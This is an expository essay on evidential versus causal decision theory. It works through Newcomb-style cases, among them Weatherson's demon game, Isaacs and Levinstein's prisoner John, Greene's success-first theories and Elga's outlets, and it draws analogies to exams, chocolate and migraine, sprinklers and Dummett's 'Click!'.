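An evidentialist would dispute that the two women face the same decision. When they choose whether to pay the fee, Eva, unlike Casey, expects to buy if she looks. Isaacs and Levinstein reject Wells's case for this reason, although they also reject EDT. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) finds four possible decision problems in the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. The table gives this some support, since buyers average $333 more than non-buyers among agents who see the same light.

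But Eva loses even if she doesn't foresee what she will do. If she wrongly expected to take the box for free after looking, she would skip the fee, look, buy, and lose $2,000 on average. Buying also never turns an invoice into a cheque. The $333 advantage comes from how the light sorts the rounds, because the light is a common effect of the forecast and the coin, like the broken door in Stern's burglary case.

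Weatherson adds that two players of Newcomb's problem also have different expectations, since a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If different expectations make it unfair to compare the players' wealth, then the original argument against CDT, which relies on that comparison, is also unfair.

Eva would earn as much as Casey if she could bind herself to skip the fee and take the box for free. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, and still does better. This is a good reply, but it also applies to causalists who say they would have committed to one-boxing before the scan if they could have.

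An agent that learned by the law of effect would do worse here if it sorted its rounds more carefully. It would buy every time if it kept separate averages for each state of the light, but it would take the box for free if it kept one average for each act.

Weatherson describes a different game that avoids the complaint about the players' expectations. The agent sees how a fair coin has landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon that has predicted the agent's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then tries to guess how it landed. Any sensible theory recommends Up after heads. After tails, EDT recommends Down, because a foreseen Down brings 44 points and a foreseen Up brings an average of 34. But an agent who follows EDT averages only 42 points a game, because the demon can work out from the agent's choice how the coin landed. A version of CDT that Gallow developed recommends Up after tails as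 well, although some other versions recommend Down. An agent who always says Up averages 127 points a game, because the demon has to guess at random.

The whole advantage comes from the games in which the coin lands heads, where both agents say Up but a wrong guess by the demon is worth 400 points. If that prize were below 60 points, EDT would earn more, even though the choice after tails would be unchanged. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use average wealth to decide between theories, but he doesn't claim that his game refutes EDT.

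### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein think they have a clearer case of EDT managing the news. John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he sees a red or green light in each of two rounds. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

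John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90 percent confident that the coin landed tails. If he pays, he has to allow that the light may be red because he also paid in an earlier round, so red is weaker evidence of torture. In a version of the case with lights of different brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to form beliefs after memory loss, his credence in torture is only 86.7 percent if he pays. EDT therefore recommends paying, as long as he cares enough about avoiding torture, although paying can't change how the coin landed.

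If there are 2,000 such prisoners, half with each result of the coin, and none of them pays, they see about 1,800 red lights after tails and 200 after heads. If all of them pay, they see about 1,890 after tails and 290 after heads. Paying adds 90 red lights to each group, so a smaller share of red lights comes before torture. That smaller share is the good news, but the captors torture 1,000 prisoners either way.

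Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that predicts migraines to send false warnings along with the real ones, so that each warning is less worrying. Anyone who judges a theory by how well its followers do must treat John's situation as evidence against EDT, since people who pay lose money and suffer just as much torture as those who don't. An evidentialist could point out that a red light is followed by torture less often for people who pay, but John has no reason to care about that rate.

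An agent can one-box without trying to manage the news. *Functional decision theory*, which evaluates choices by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure had a different output, recommends one-boxing but implies that John should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that EDT's reason for one-boxing is faulty, whether or not one-boxing is the right choice in Newcomb's problem.

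The case works only because John forgets or, in another version, because he has a twin who is sure to choose as he does. If he remembered the earlier round and had no twin, he would learn nothing about the coin by paying, and EDT would recommend keeping the dollar. So the case is a serious objection to EDT as a general theory, but it doesn't show that an agent with a complete record would be mistaken to follow it.

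### Testing decision theories like medicines

Some philosophers keep the link between rationality and success but give up the EDT formula. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes that we judge a decision theory as a pharmacologist judges a drug, by running an experiment, here an imaginary one, on how its users fare. The result depends on what the experimenter varies and what she holds fixed:

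| What varies | How the experiment treats the forecast | What does better in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Holds it fixed | Two-boxing |
| The act | Lets it vary with the act | One-boxing |
| The agent's decision theory | Lets the predictor respond to the theory | A theory that recommends one-boxing |

CDT fits the first row and EDT the second. Success-first theories belong in the third because they evaluate the effects of using a theory rather than those of a single act. They can therefore recommend one-boxing on causal grounds, because an agent that uses such a theory causes an accurate predictor to fill the box.

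An agent's record from ordinary play belongs in the second row, because the agent varied its acts and nobody controlled the forecasts. By Greene's standard, such a record shows a correlation but not the merits of a decision theory. To learn about those merits, the agent would have to follow one rule for a long stretch and then another, giving the predictor time to respond to each. The earlier learner that assigned values to whole policies did something close to this.

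Greene doesn't think EDT's earnings vindicate it. If both boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing, and followers of either usually get $1,000. Agents who would leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million usually get the million. Wells describes a version in which the agent can pay to keep the opaque box closed until it has chosen. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, EDT recommends paying up to $799,000. An agent that looked for free and still took one box would earn more than one that paid. Wells calls such an agent insane, but Greene counts its success in its favour.

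Success-first theories also differ from EDT about smoking. If Fisher's gene existed, neither a smoker's choice nor the decision theory he used could affect whether he had it. If he quit because of his decision theory, he would lose the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer.

Greene sets conditions for a fair experiment. The agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate, and their rewards must not depend on the name of the theory they use. A demon that killed everyone who followed CDT would not discredit the theory, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu drug would not show that the drug doesn't work.

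It also matters when the agent adopts its decision theory. The experiment begins when the agent can adopt one, so if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can have affected it. In the fixed-in-advance game, an agent might already follow the rule "one-box once the record favours it" when the predictor prepares the boxes. The rule then helps to explain why later boxes are full. If the agent adopts the rule only on day 50, it does so too late to affect any of the boxes.

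Greene finds none of the existing success-first theories fully satisfactory. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", for instance, sticks to plans it has made, so it gains nothing if it first hears about the predictor after the forecast. A causalist has the more basic objection that even if being a committed one-boxer may have been good for the agent when the predictor scanned it, that doesn't make it rational to give up $1,000 now. Greene replies that decision theories are the right thing to test, which the causalist denies.

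### The outlets and the stun gun

Adam Elga's dialogue *newcomb university* turns the argument from wealth into one about pain. In it, a building's outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If the scan predicts a touch, the outlet shocks a person who touches it and gives a slightly worse shock, from a distance, to a person who doesn't. If the scan predicts no touch, the outlet gives no shocks, and plays a pleasant melody if someone touches it. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey touches every outlet, but every outlet shocks him and nobody has ever heard the melody. The building's cats touch an outlet once, get a shock and then stay away, in line with the law of effect.

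Causey can defend himself as Lewis did. At each outlet he could get only a shock or a worse one, and he chose the milder one. He might wish to become someone who doesn't touch outlets, but that wish wouldn't show that he chose badly given the kind of person he was.

His colleague Evidentia follows EDT and wants to spare her visitor, Neutra, as much pain as possible. Last week a device predicted whether Evidentia would use a stun gun on Neutra today. If it predicted that she would, it left Neutra alone. Otherwise it gave Neutra twenty shocks. Evidentia takes out the stun gun because using it is a sign that Neutra will have suffered one shock in total instead of twenty. Neutra tries to tell her what happened last week, but Evidentia covers her ears. Either answer would persuade her not to shoot, and not shooting would be a sign that the device had given Neutra the twenty shocks.

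If Evidentia had a record of earlier visitors, it would probably show one shock for each person she shot and twenty for each person she spared. The rule that protects the cats would then require her to keep shooting people.

Neutra thinks both professors are irrational. But the two decisions have the same structure, so if a theory implies that Causey should leave the outlets alone, it should also imply that Evidentia should fire. Elga suspects that inessential details of the stories mislead our intuitions about at least one of them. Readers may doubt, for example, that the outlets work as Causey says. If Causey took that doubt seriously enough, CDT would also require him to keep his fingers out. An agent that knows only its record has better grounds for this doubt than Causey, because nobody has told it how the outlets work. Elga concludes that defenders of either theory must also explain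 why the opposite answer is so tempting.

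## What do exam grades and similar cases show?

Exams, headaches and lawn sprinklers are more familiar than predictors and boxes, so judgements about them may be more reliable. How much we can learn from these cases about an agent with a record of Newcomb games depends on whether the act causes the outcome, whether the agent learned the correlation from its own choices, and whether the correlation still holds once the agent knows its reasons for acting.

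### An exam that counts

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses numbers to show why "I will either pass or fail, so why study?" is a mistake:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if she fails. But she thinks she has a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and only a 20 percent chance if she doesn't. The expected utilities are

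studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

CDT can give the same figures. Suppose she is 20 percent sure that she would pass either way, 70 percent sure that she would pass only if she studied, and 10 percent sure that she would fail either way. Studying is worthwhile because of the 70 percent. An agent that knows the rules of Newcomb's problem gives no credence to the corresponding hypothesis, that the box will be full only if it takes one box.

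In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studying is both "efficacious" and "auspicious", because it helps bring about a good result and is also a sign of one. One-boxing is only auspicious. Students are right to act on a record of studying and passing, but this doesn't show that an agent should act on a record of one-boxing and finding a million.

A teacher can also link the act to the outcome. In *Problem Set 2*, from an MIT course on paradox and infinity, a student chooses between a party and studying for tomorrow's exam. If she studies, she will pass, and the evening and result together are worth 18. If she goes to the party, she gets 35 if the exam is easy and −25 if it is hard. If the chance of a hard exam is 20 percent whatever she does, the party has an expected value of 23, so she should go. But if an "evil teacher" who knows that she has been partying sets a hard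 exam with a probability of 70 percent, the party's expected value falls to −7, so she should study.

EDT and CDT agree here because the party causes the harder exam. Suppose the teacher instead writes the exam the day before, using a forecast that produces the same probabilities. EDT still recommends studying, but CDT's recommendation is unstable. A student about to study should expect an easy exam and prefer the party, while one about to go to the party should expect a hard exam and prefer to study. This is closer to Death in Damascus than to Newcomb's problem, because the better act depends on whether the exam is easy or hard.

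### A mark that the teacher has already written down

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a 2013 post defending evidential reasoning, describes a maths teacher who tells a student on the first day of the semester that he knows her very well and has already written down her mark for the coming exam. She can study as usual or not at all.

If the teacher is always right, the post recommends studying, just as it recommends one-boxing. If his forecasts are no better than chance, she should enjoy her free time. If he is always wrong, and gives the best marks to those who will do worst, she should hand in an empty exam paper. The post concludes that fatalists, who stop trying because the outcome is already fixed, tend to lose. (They would do very well under the teacher who is always wrong.)

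The story leaves open whether the exam still affects the mark. A commenter on the post distinguished three versions:

- **No prediction.** Studying improves the student's exam, and the exam determines her mark.
- **A perfect prediction, but the exam counts.** The student's character influences both the teacher's prediction and how much she studies. Studying improves the exam and so the mark. The prediction affects nothing.
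- **Only the prediction counts.** The student's character influences the prediction, which determines her mark. Her character also influences how much she studies, but this affects only an exam that the teacher ignores.

The commenter thinks the student should study in all of these cases. If the exam counts, a prediction she never sees gives her no reason to stop studying. And if the prediction is perfect, replacing the exam with the prediction changes nothing, because each choice still goes with the same mark.

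A causalist can agree about the version in which the exam counts. Someone who has caught the same train many times can predict that she will catch it today, but only because she expects to go to the station. The disagreement is about the version in which the prediction counts instead of the exam. Suppose the student studies and gets a good mark. If the exam counted, she would have got a bad mark without studying. If only the prediction counted, the causalist thinks she would have got the good mark anyway and had more free time. The same things will happen after each choice in both versions, but the versions differ in what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

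Even in the first respect, they match only because the prediction is perfect. If the teacher predicts correctly 90 percent of the time and ignores the exam, one in ten students who study will get a bad mark, however well they do on it.

### Twenty terms of marks

When only the prediction counts, the student faces a kind of Newcomb problem. Suppose she has been in this position for 20 terms and remembers them all. The numbers are only an illustration:

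| | Terms | Good marks | Share of good marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Did not study | 8 | 2 | 25% |

A good mark is worth 100 to her, and studying costs her 20. If she treats this term as one more of the same kind, EDT compares

studying: 10/12 × 100 − 20 ≈ 63

not studying: 2/8 × 100 = 25

and recommends studying. CDT uses one probability of a good mark for both acts. If she takes it from all 20 terms, it is 60 percent, and CDT compares

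studying: 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40

not studying: 0.6 × 100 = 60

She might use a different probability, such as 83 percent if she is sure she will study, but not studying would still be ahead by 20.

EDT recommends studying if the correlation is above 0.2, because studying is a fifth as bad as a good mark is good. The learned correlation is about 0.58. With so few terms, its standard error is about 0.19, so it is only about two standard errors above the threshold.

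The student may not know whether the exam counts. She is then like an agent that suspects its choice fills the box, and CDT recommends studying if she is more than about 34 percent sure that studying improves her mark by as much as the record suggests. Most real students are much surer than that, which may explain why studying still feels right in the story about the teacher, even to people who would take both boxes.

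She could look for terms in which her exam was much better or worse than her preparation would suggest. If she studied hard, wrote a terrible exam because she was ill, and still got a good mark, the teacher probably ignored the exam.

She also has to ask how the teacher came to know her so well. If he predicts from her past play, CDT too could recommend studying in every term but the last.

### What if diligence explains the marks?

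Suppose the student is more diligent in some terms than in others. Her diligence at the start of term influences whether she studies, and the teacher bases the mark on it. The same 20 terms could then look like this:

| | Terms she studied | Good marks | Terms she did not study | Good marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent terms | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Idle terms | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All terms | 12 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

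The mark follows her diligence exactly, and studying makes no difference to it within either kind of term. If she knows this is a diligent term, EDT compares 80 for studying with 100 for not studying. If she knows it is an idle one, EDT compares −20 with 0. EDT therefore agrees with CDT, as the tickle defence predicts.

Weaker self-knowledge might not be enough to stop EDT from recommending that she study. If her choice is still as closely tied to her diligence as it was in the record, EDT recommends studying unless she is at least about 94 percent sure that the term is diligent or about 92 percent sure that it is idle.

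Diligence can explain her record only if it changes from term to term, unlike the eye colour in Bluecomb.

Diligence makes less difference to the advice if the exam counts. Diligent students may also listen in class, so the record could make studying look more useful than it is. But according to both theories, a student who knows how diligent she is should still study if studying itself raises her chance of a good mark by more than 20 percentage points.

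### Chocolate and migraine

Price, in *Agency and probabilistic causality*, imagines a discovery that chocolate does not cause migraine. Instead, an early stage of the attack makes people eat chocolate, and the headache comes later. *Egan and Agents*, a paper that proposes a revised EDT, gives numbers for a chocolate lover called Coco. A migraine is worth −100 to him and eating chocolate is worth 1. He is 90 percent likely to be in the early stage if he eats chocolate and 20 percent likely if he doesn't, and a migraine always follows the early stage. The EDT formula gives

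eating: 0.9 × (−100) + 1 = −89

abstaining: 0.2 × (−100) = −20

so Coco should apparently abstain. CDT uses the same probability of migraine for both acts, so eating is better by 1.

Price denies that EDT recommends abstaining. The people behind the 20 percent figure mostly abstained because they didn't want chocolate. Coco would abstain for a different reason, to avoid a sign of migraine, and that reason has nothing to do with whether an attack has begun. Price thinks Coco can't know how common migraine is among people who abstain for that reason, so Coco should leave migraine out of the calculation and eat the chocolate.

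The agent's reason for acting can even reverse the correlation. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* describes a case in which carriers of one gene live to 100 and carriers of another die at about 40. Suppose 90 percent of the long-lived carriers press button A without thinking, and 10 percent of the short-lived carriers press it because they have reasoned that pressing it is a sign of long life. A stranger's pressing A is then evidence that the stranger will live long, but anyone who presses it because of this reasoning must have the gene of the short-lived group.

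*Egan and Agents* replies to Price that only one of Coco's two probabilities is unknown. If he eats the chocolate, the early stage of a migraine probably explains why he wanted it. The paper proposes using the same made-up probability for both acts, by default the average of 90 and 20 percent. Eating is then worth −54 and abstaining −55. But any shared probability would favour eating by 1, and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem by $1,000. Under the proposal, agents ignore a correlation whenever the act doesn't influence the state. The paper defends this by arguing that Coco either is or isn't in the early stage, whatever he does, so EDT must misjudge one of his options. Evidentialists accept that his choice doesn't affect the early stage, but deny that this makes the correlation irrelevant.

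Coco could learn the unknown probability by keeping a diary. He would need to record his cravings, sometimes resist them for fear of a migraine, and count how often he got one anyway.

Real migraines may resemble Price's story. Goadsby (2019), in *Primary headache disorders*, explains that patients can feel tired, yawn and crave sweet food in the hours or days before the pain. He suggests that some eat chocolate six to eight hours before a migraine because the attack has already started. On his account, these patients have noticed a real association but mistaken its cause. *Old Habits Die Hard* studied patient diaries and found that cravings in the hours before an attack were associated with eating chocolate. Patients who had said they avoided chocolate were more likely to report eating it before attacks, perhaps because they were the ones who had noticed the pattern.

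An experimenter can break the link between craving and eating by deciding who gets chocolate and who gets a placebo, just as an agent can toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. *Dietary Patterns and Migraine* reports that in 23 of 25 studies some patients named chocolate as a trigger, but that placebo trials found no significant difference in attacks between chocolate and placebo. *To Eat or Not to Eat* concludes that doctors should not tell migraine patients to avoid chocolate. The placebo trials are evidence against chocolate as a common trigger, though they don't show that cravings explain the association in every patient.

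An agent may also misremember its record. In *Self-reported triggers vs prospectively statistically determined factors associated with attacks in individuals* (2017), Donoghue, Boucher and colleagues cite their earlier finding that fewer than 20 percent of the triggers patients suspected were statistically associated with attacks in data the patients recorded at the time. Some real triggers may have gone undetected, but the result is a good reason to write down each round as it happens.

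So the chocolate case supports recording one's inclinations and reasons along with one's acts, but it is a poor reason to ignore a Newcomb record that already includes them. The early stage of a migraine influences Coco through a craving, which he can notice and resist, whereas an act predictor would also foresee whether he resists. If people who resisted out of fear almost never got a migraine, and those who gave in almost always did, Coco's case would be much more like Newcomb's problem, and EDT would recommend abstaining.

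### The farmer who tried the sprinklers

*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* defends EDT with the case of a farmer who wants rain for his crops. Rain is more likely when his lawn is wet, and his sprinklers make the lawn wet. Critics say EDT would have him turn on the sprinklers in the hope of rain. The post answers that he knows the sprinklers won't bring rain because he has tried them and seen no extra rain.

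Suppose the farmer runs the sprinklers on 50 of 100 days, and it rains on 15 of those days and 15 of the others. The lawn is wet on 65 days, and it rains on 30 of them, or 46 percent. It never rains on the 35 days when the lawn stays dry. A wet lawn is therefore good evidence of rain, but turning on the sprinklers is no evidence of it. The farmer is choosing whether to turn on the sprinklers, so EDT tells him to leave them off.

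The farmer would be wrong to chain the two correlations together. In the post's example, learning that a die roll is even raises the probability of a four from 1/6 to 1/3, and a two is always even, but rolling a two rules out a four. The post nevertheless holds that a farmer who knew only the two facts about wet lawns should run the sprinklers, because he would have nothing better to go on. This is less convincing, since anyone who has just turned on a sprinkler knows why the lawn is wet. Similarly, the patient in *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* who gives the hospital a wrong address to avoid bad test results learns nothing when no letter comes.

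One commenter objects that EDT can't express the difference between seeing and doing. Fast sprinters are more likely to wear Olympic gold medals, but putting on a medal won't make anyone faster. Another replies that deciding to put on a medal is also an event, and we can count it separately from wearing a medal. A record of Newcomb games has the advantage that it consists of the agent's own choices.

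But even a record of choices can mislead, as it would if the farmer ran the sprinklers only after a forecast of dry weather.

The farmer and the one-boxer can both follow the rule of looking at what came after the act itself. The farmer finds no correlation and leaves the sprinklers off, while the one-boxer finds a correlation of 0.8 and takes one box. The post accepts both conclusions, and argues that reasons don't usually matter in Newcomb's problem because an accurate predictor foresees the choice whatever the reasons for it. But the farmer's experience can't settle the dispute between the theories, because CDT also tells him to leave the sprinklers off, and he never has to decide what to do about a correlation without causation.

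### Saying "Click!" to an envelope

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, discuss a case in which someone does have to decide this. In 1954 the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined that whenever he said "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contained a bill. In his example, he does this for months and cannot find an ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying it.

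Dummett considered the objection that the envelope either contains a bill or doesn't, so saying "Click!" is either useless or unnecessary. The student who sees no point in studying uses the same reasoning. Dummett replied that it doesn't follow that a bill is equally likely whether or not the word is said. Price and Liu turn the story into a Newcomb problem by charging tuppence for each "Click!", so that staying silent is better whatever is in the envelope.

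Dummett learns the correlation from his own acts, and it holds even when he says the word in order to avoid bills. But he also needs to open some envelopes without saying the word, because his creditors might have stopped sending bills.

A causalist might also pay the tuppence. If bills used to cost Dummett an average of 120 pence per envelope, paying is worthwhile as long as he thinks there is more than a 1 in 60 chance that the word keeps them away. A causalist who thinks the chance is lower might rely on the principle that a cause never comes after its effect, but Price and Liu ask why rational action should always respect that principle. If the causalist instead counts something as a cause whenever it is rational to use it as a means, Dummett can't use CDT to decide whether to say "Click!" until he has worked out in some other way whether saying it is rational.

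### How close are these cases to a Newcomb record?

| Case | Does the act cause the outcome? | Does the record come from the agent's own choices? | Does the correlation survive knowledge of the agent's reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam that counts | Yes | Yes, after several terms | Yes |
| Teacher who sees the party | Yes | No, the problem supplies the probabilities | Yes |
| Mark based only on a prediction | No | Yes, in the 20-term example | Only if the teacher foresees choices made for those reasons |
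| Chocolate and migraine | No | Only if Coco keeps a diary | No, if the craving explains it |
| Sprinklers | No | Yes | There is no correlation with rain |
| "Click!" | Disputed | Yes | Yes, in Dummett's story |
| Newcomb's problem with an act predictor | No | Yes | Yes, if the predictor foresees choices made for those reasons |

The correlation survives in the exam that counts because an act has its effects whatever the reason for it. *Egan and Agents* makes this point with a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. If he doesn't press it, the button won't kill him, whatever his reasons. But if he holds back only to avoid evidence that he is a psychopath, his restraint isn't evidence that he isn't one. When the agent's reasons change, a correlation without causation lasts only if something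 else sustains it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's ability to foresee choices made for the new reasons sustains it.

The mark based on a prediction and "Click!" are the closest matches. Someone who would study or say "Click!" while certain that it had no influence should also be willing to one-box on the basis of a record. But it is hard to be that certain in either story. Students know that studying usually works, and Dummett has found no explanation for the missing bills, so he can't rule out that the word has some effect. An agent that knows how the predictor fills the boxes can explain its record without supposing that its choice influences anything. A causalist could therefore consistently study, pay tuppence to say "Click!", and still take both boxes.
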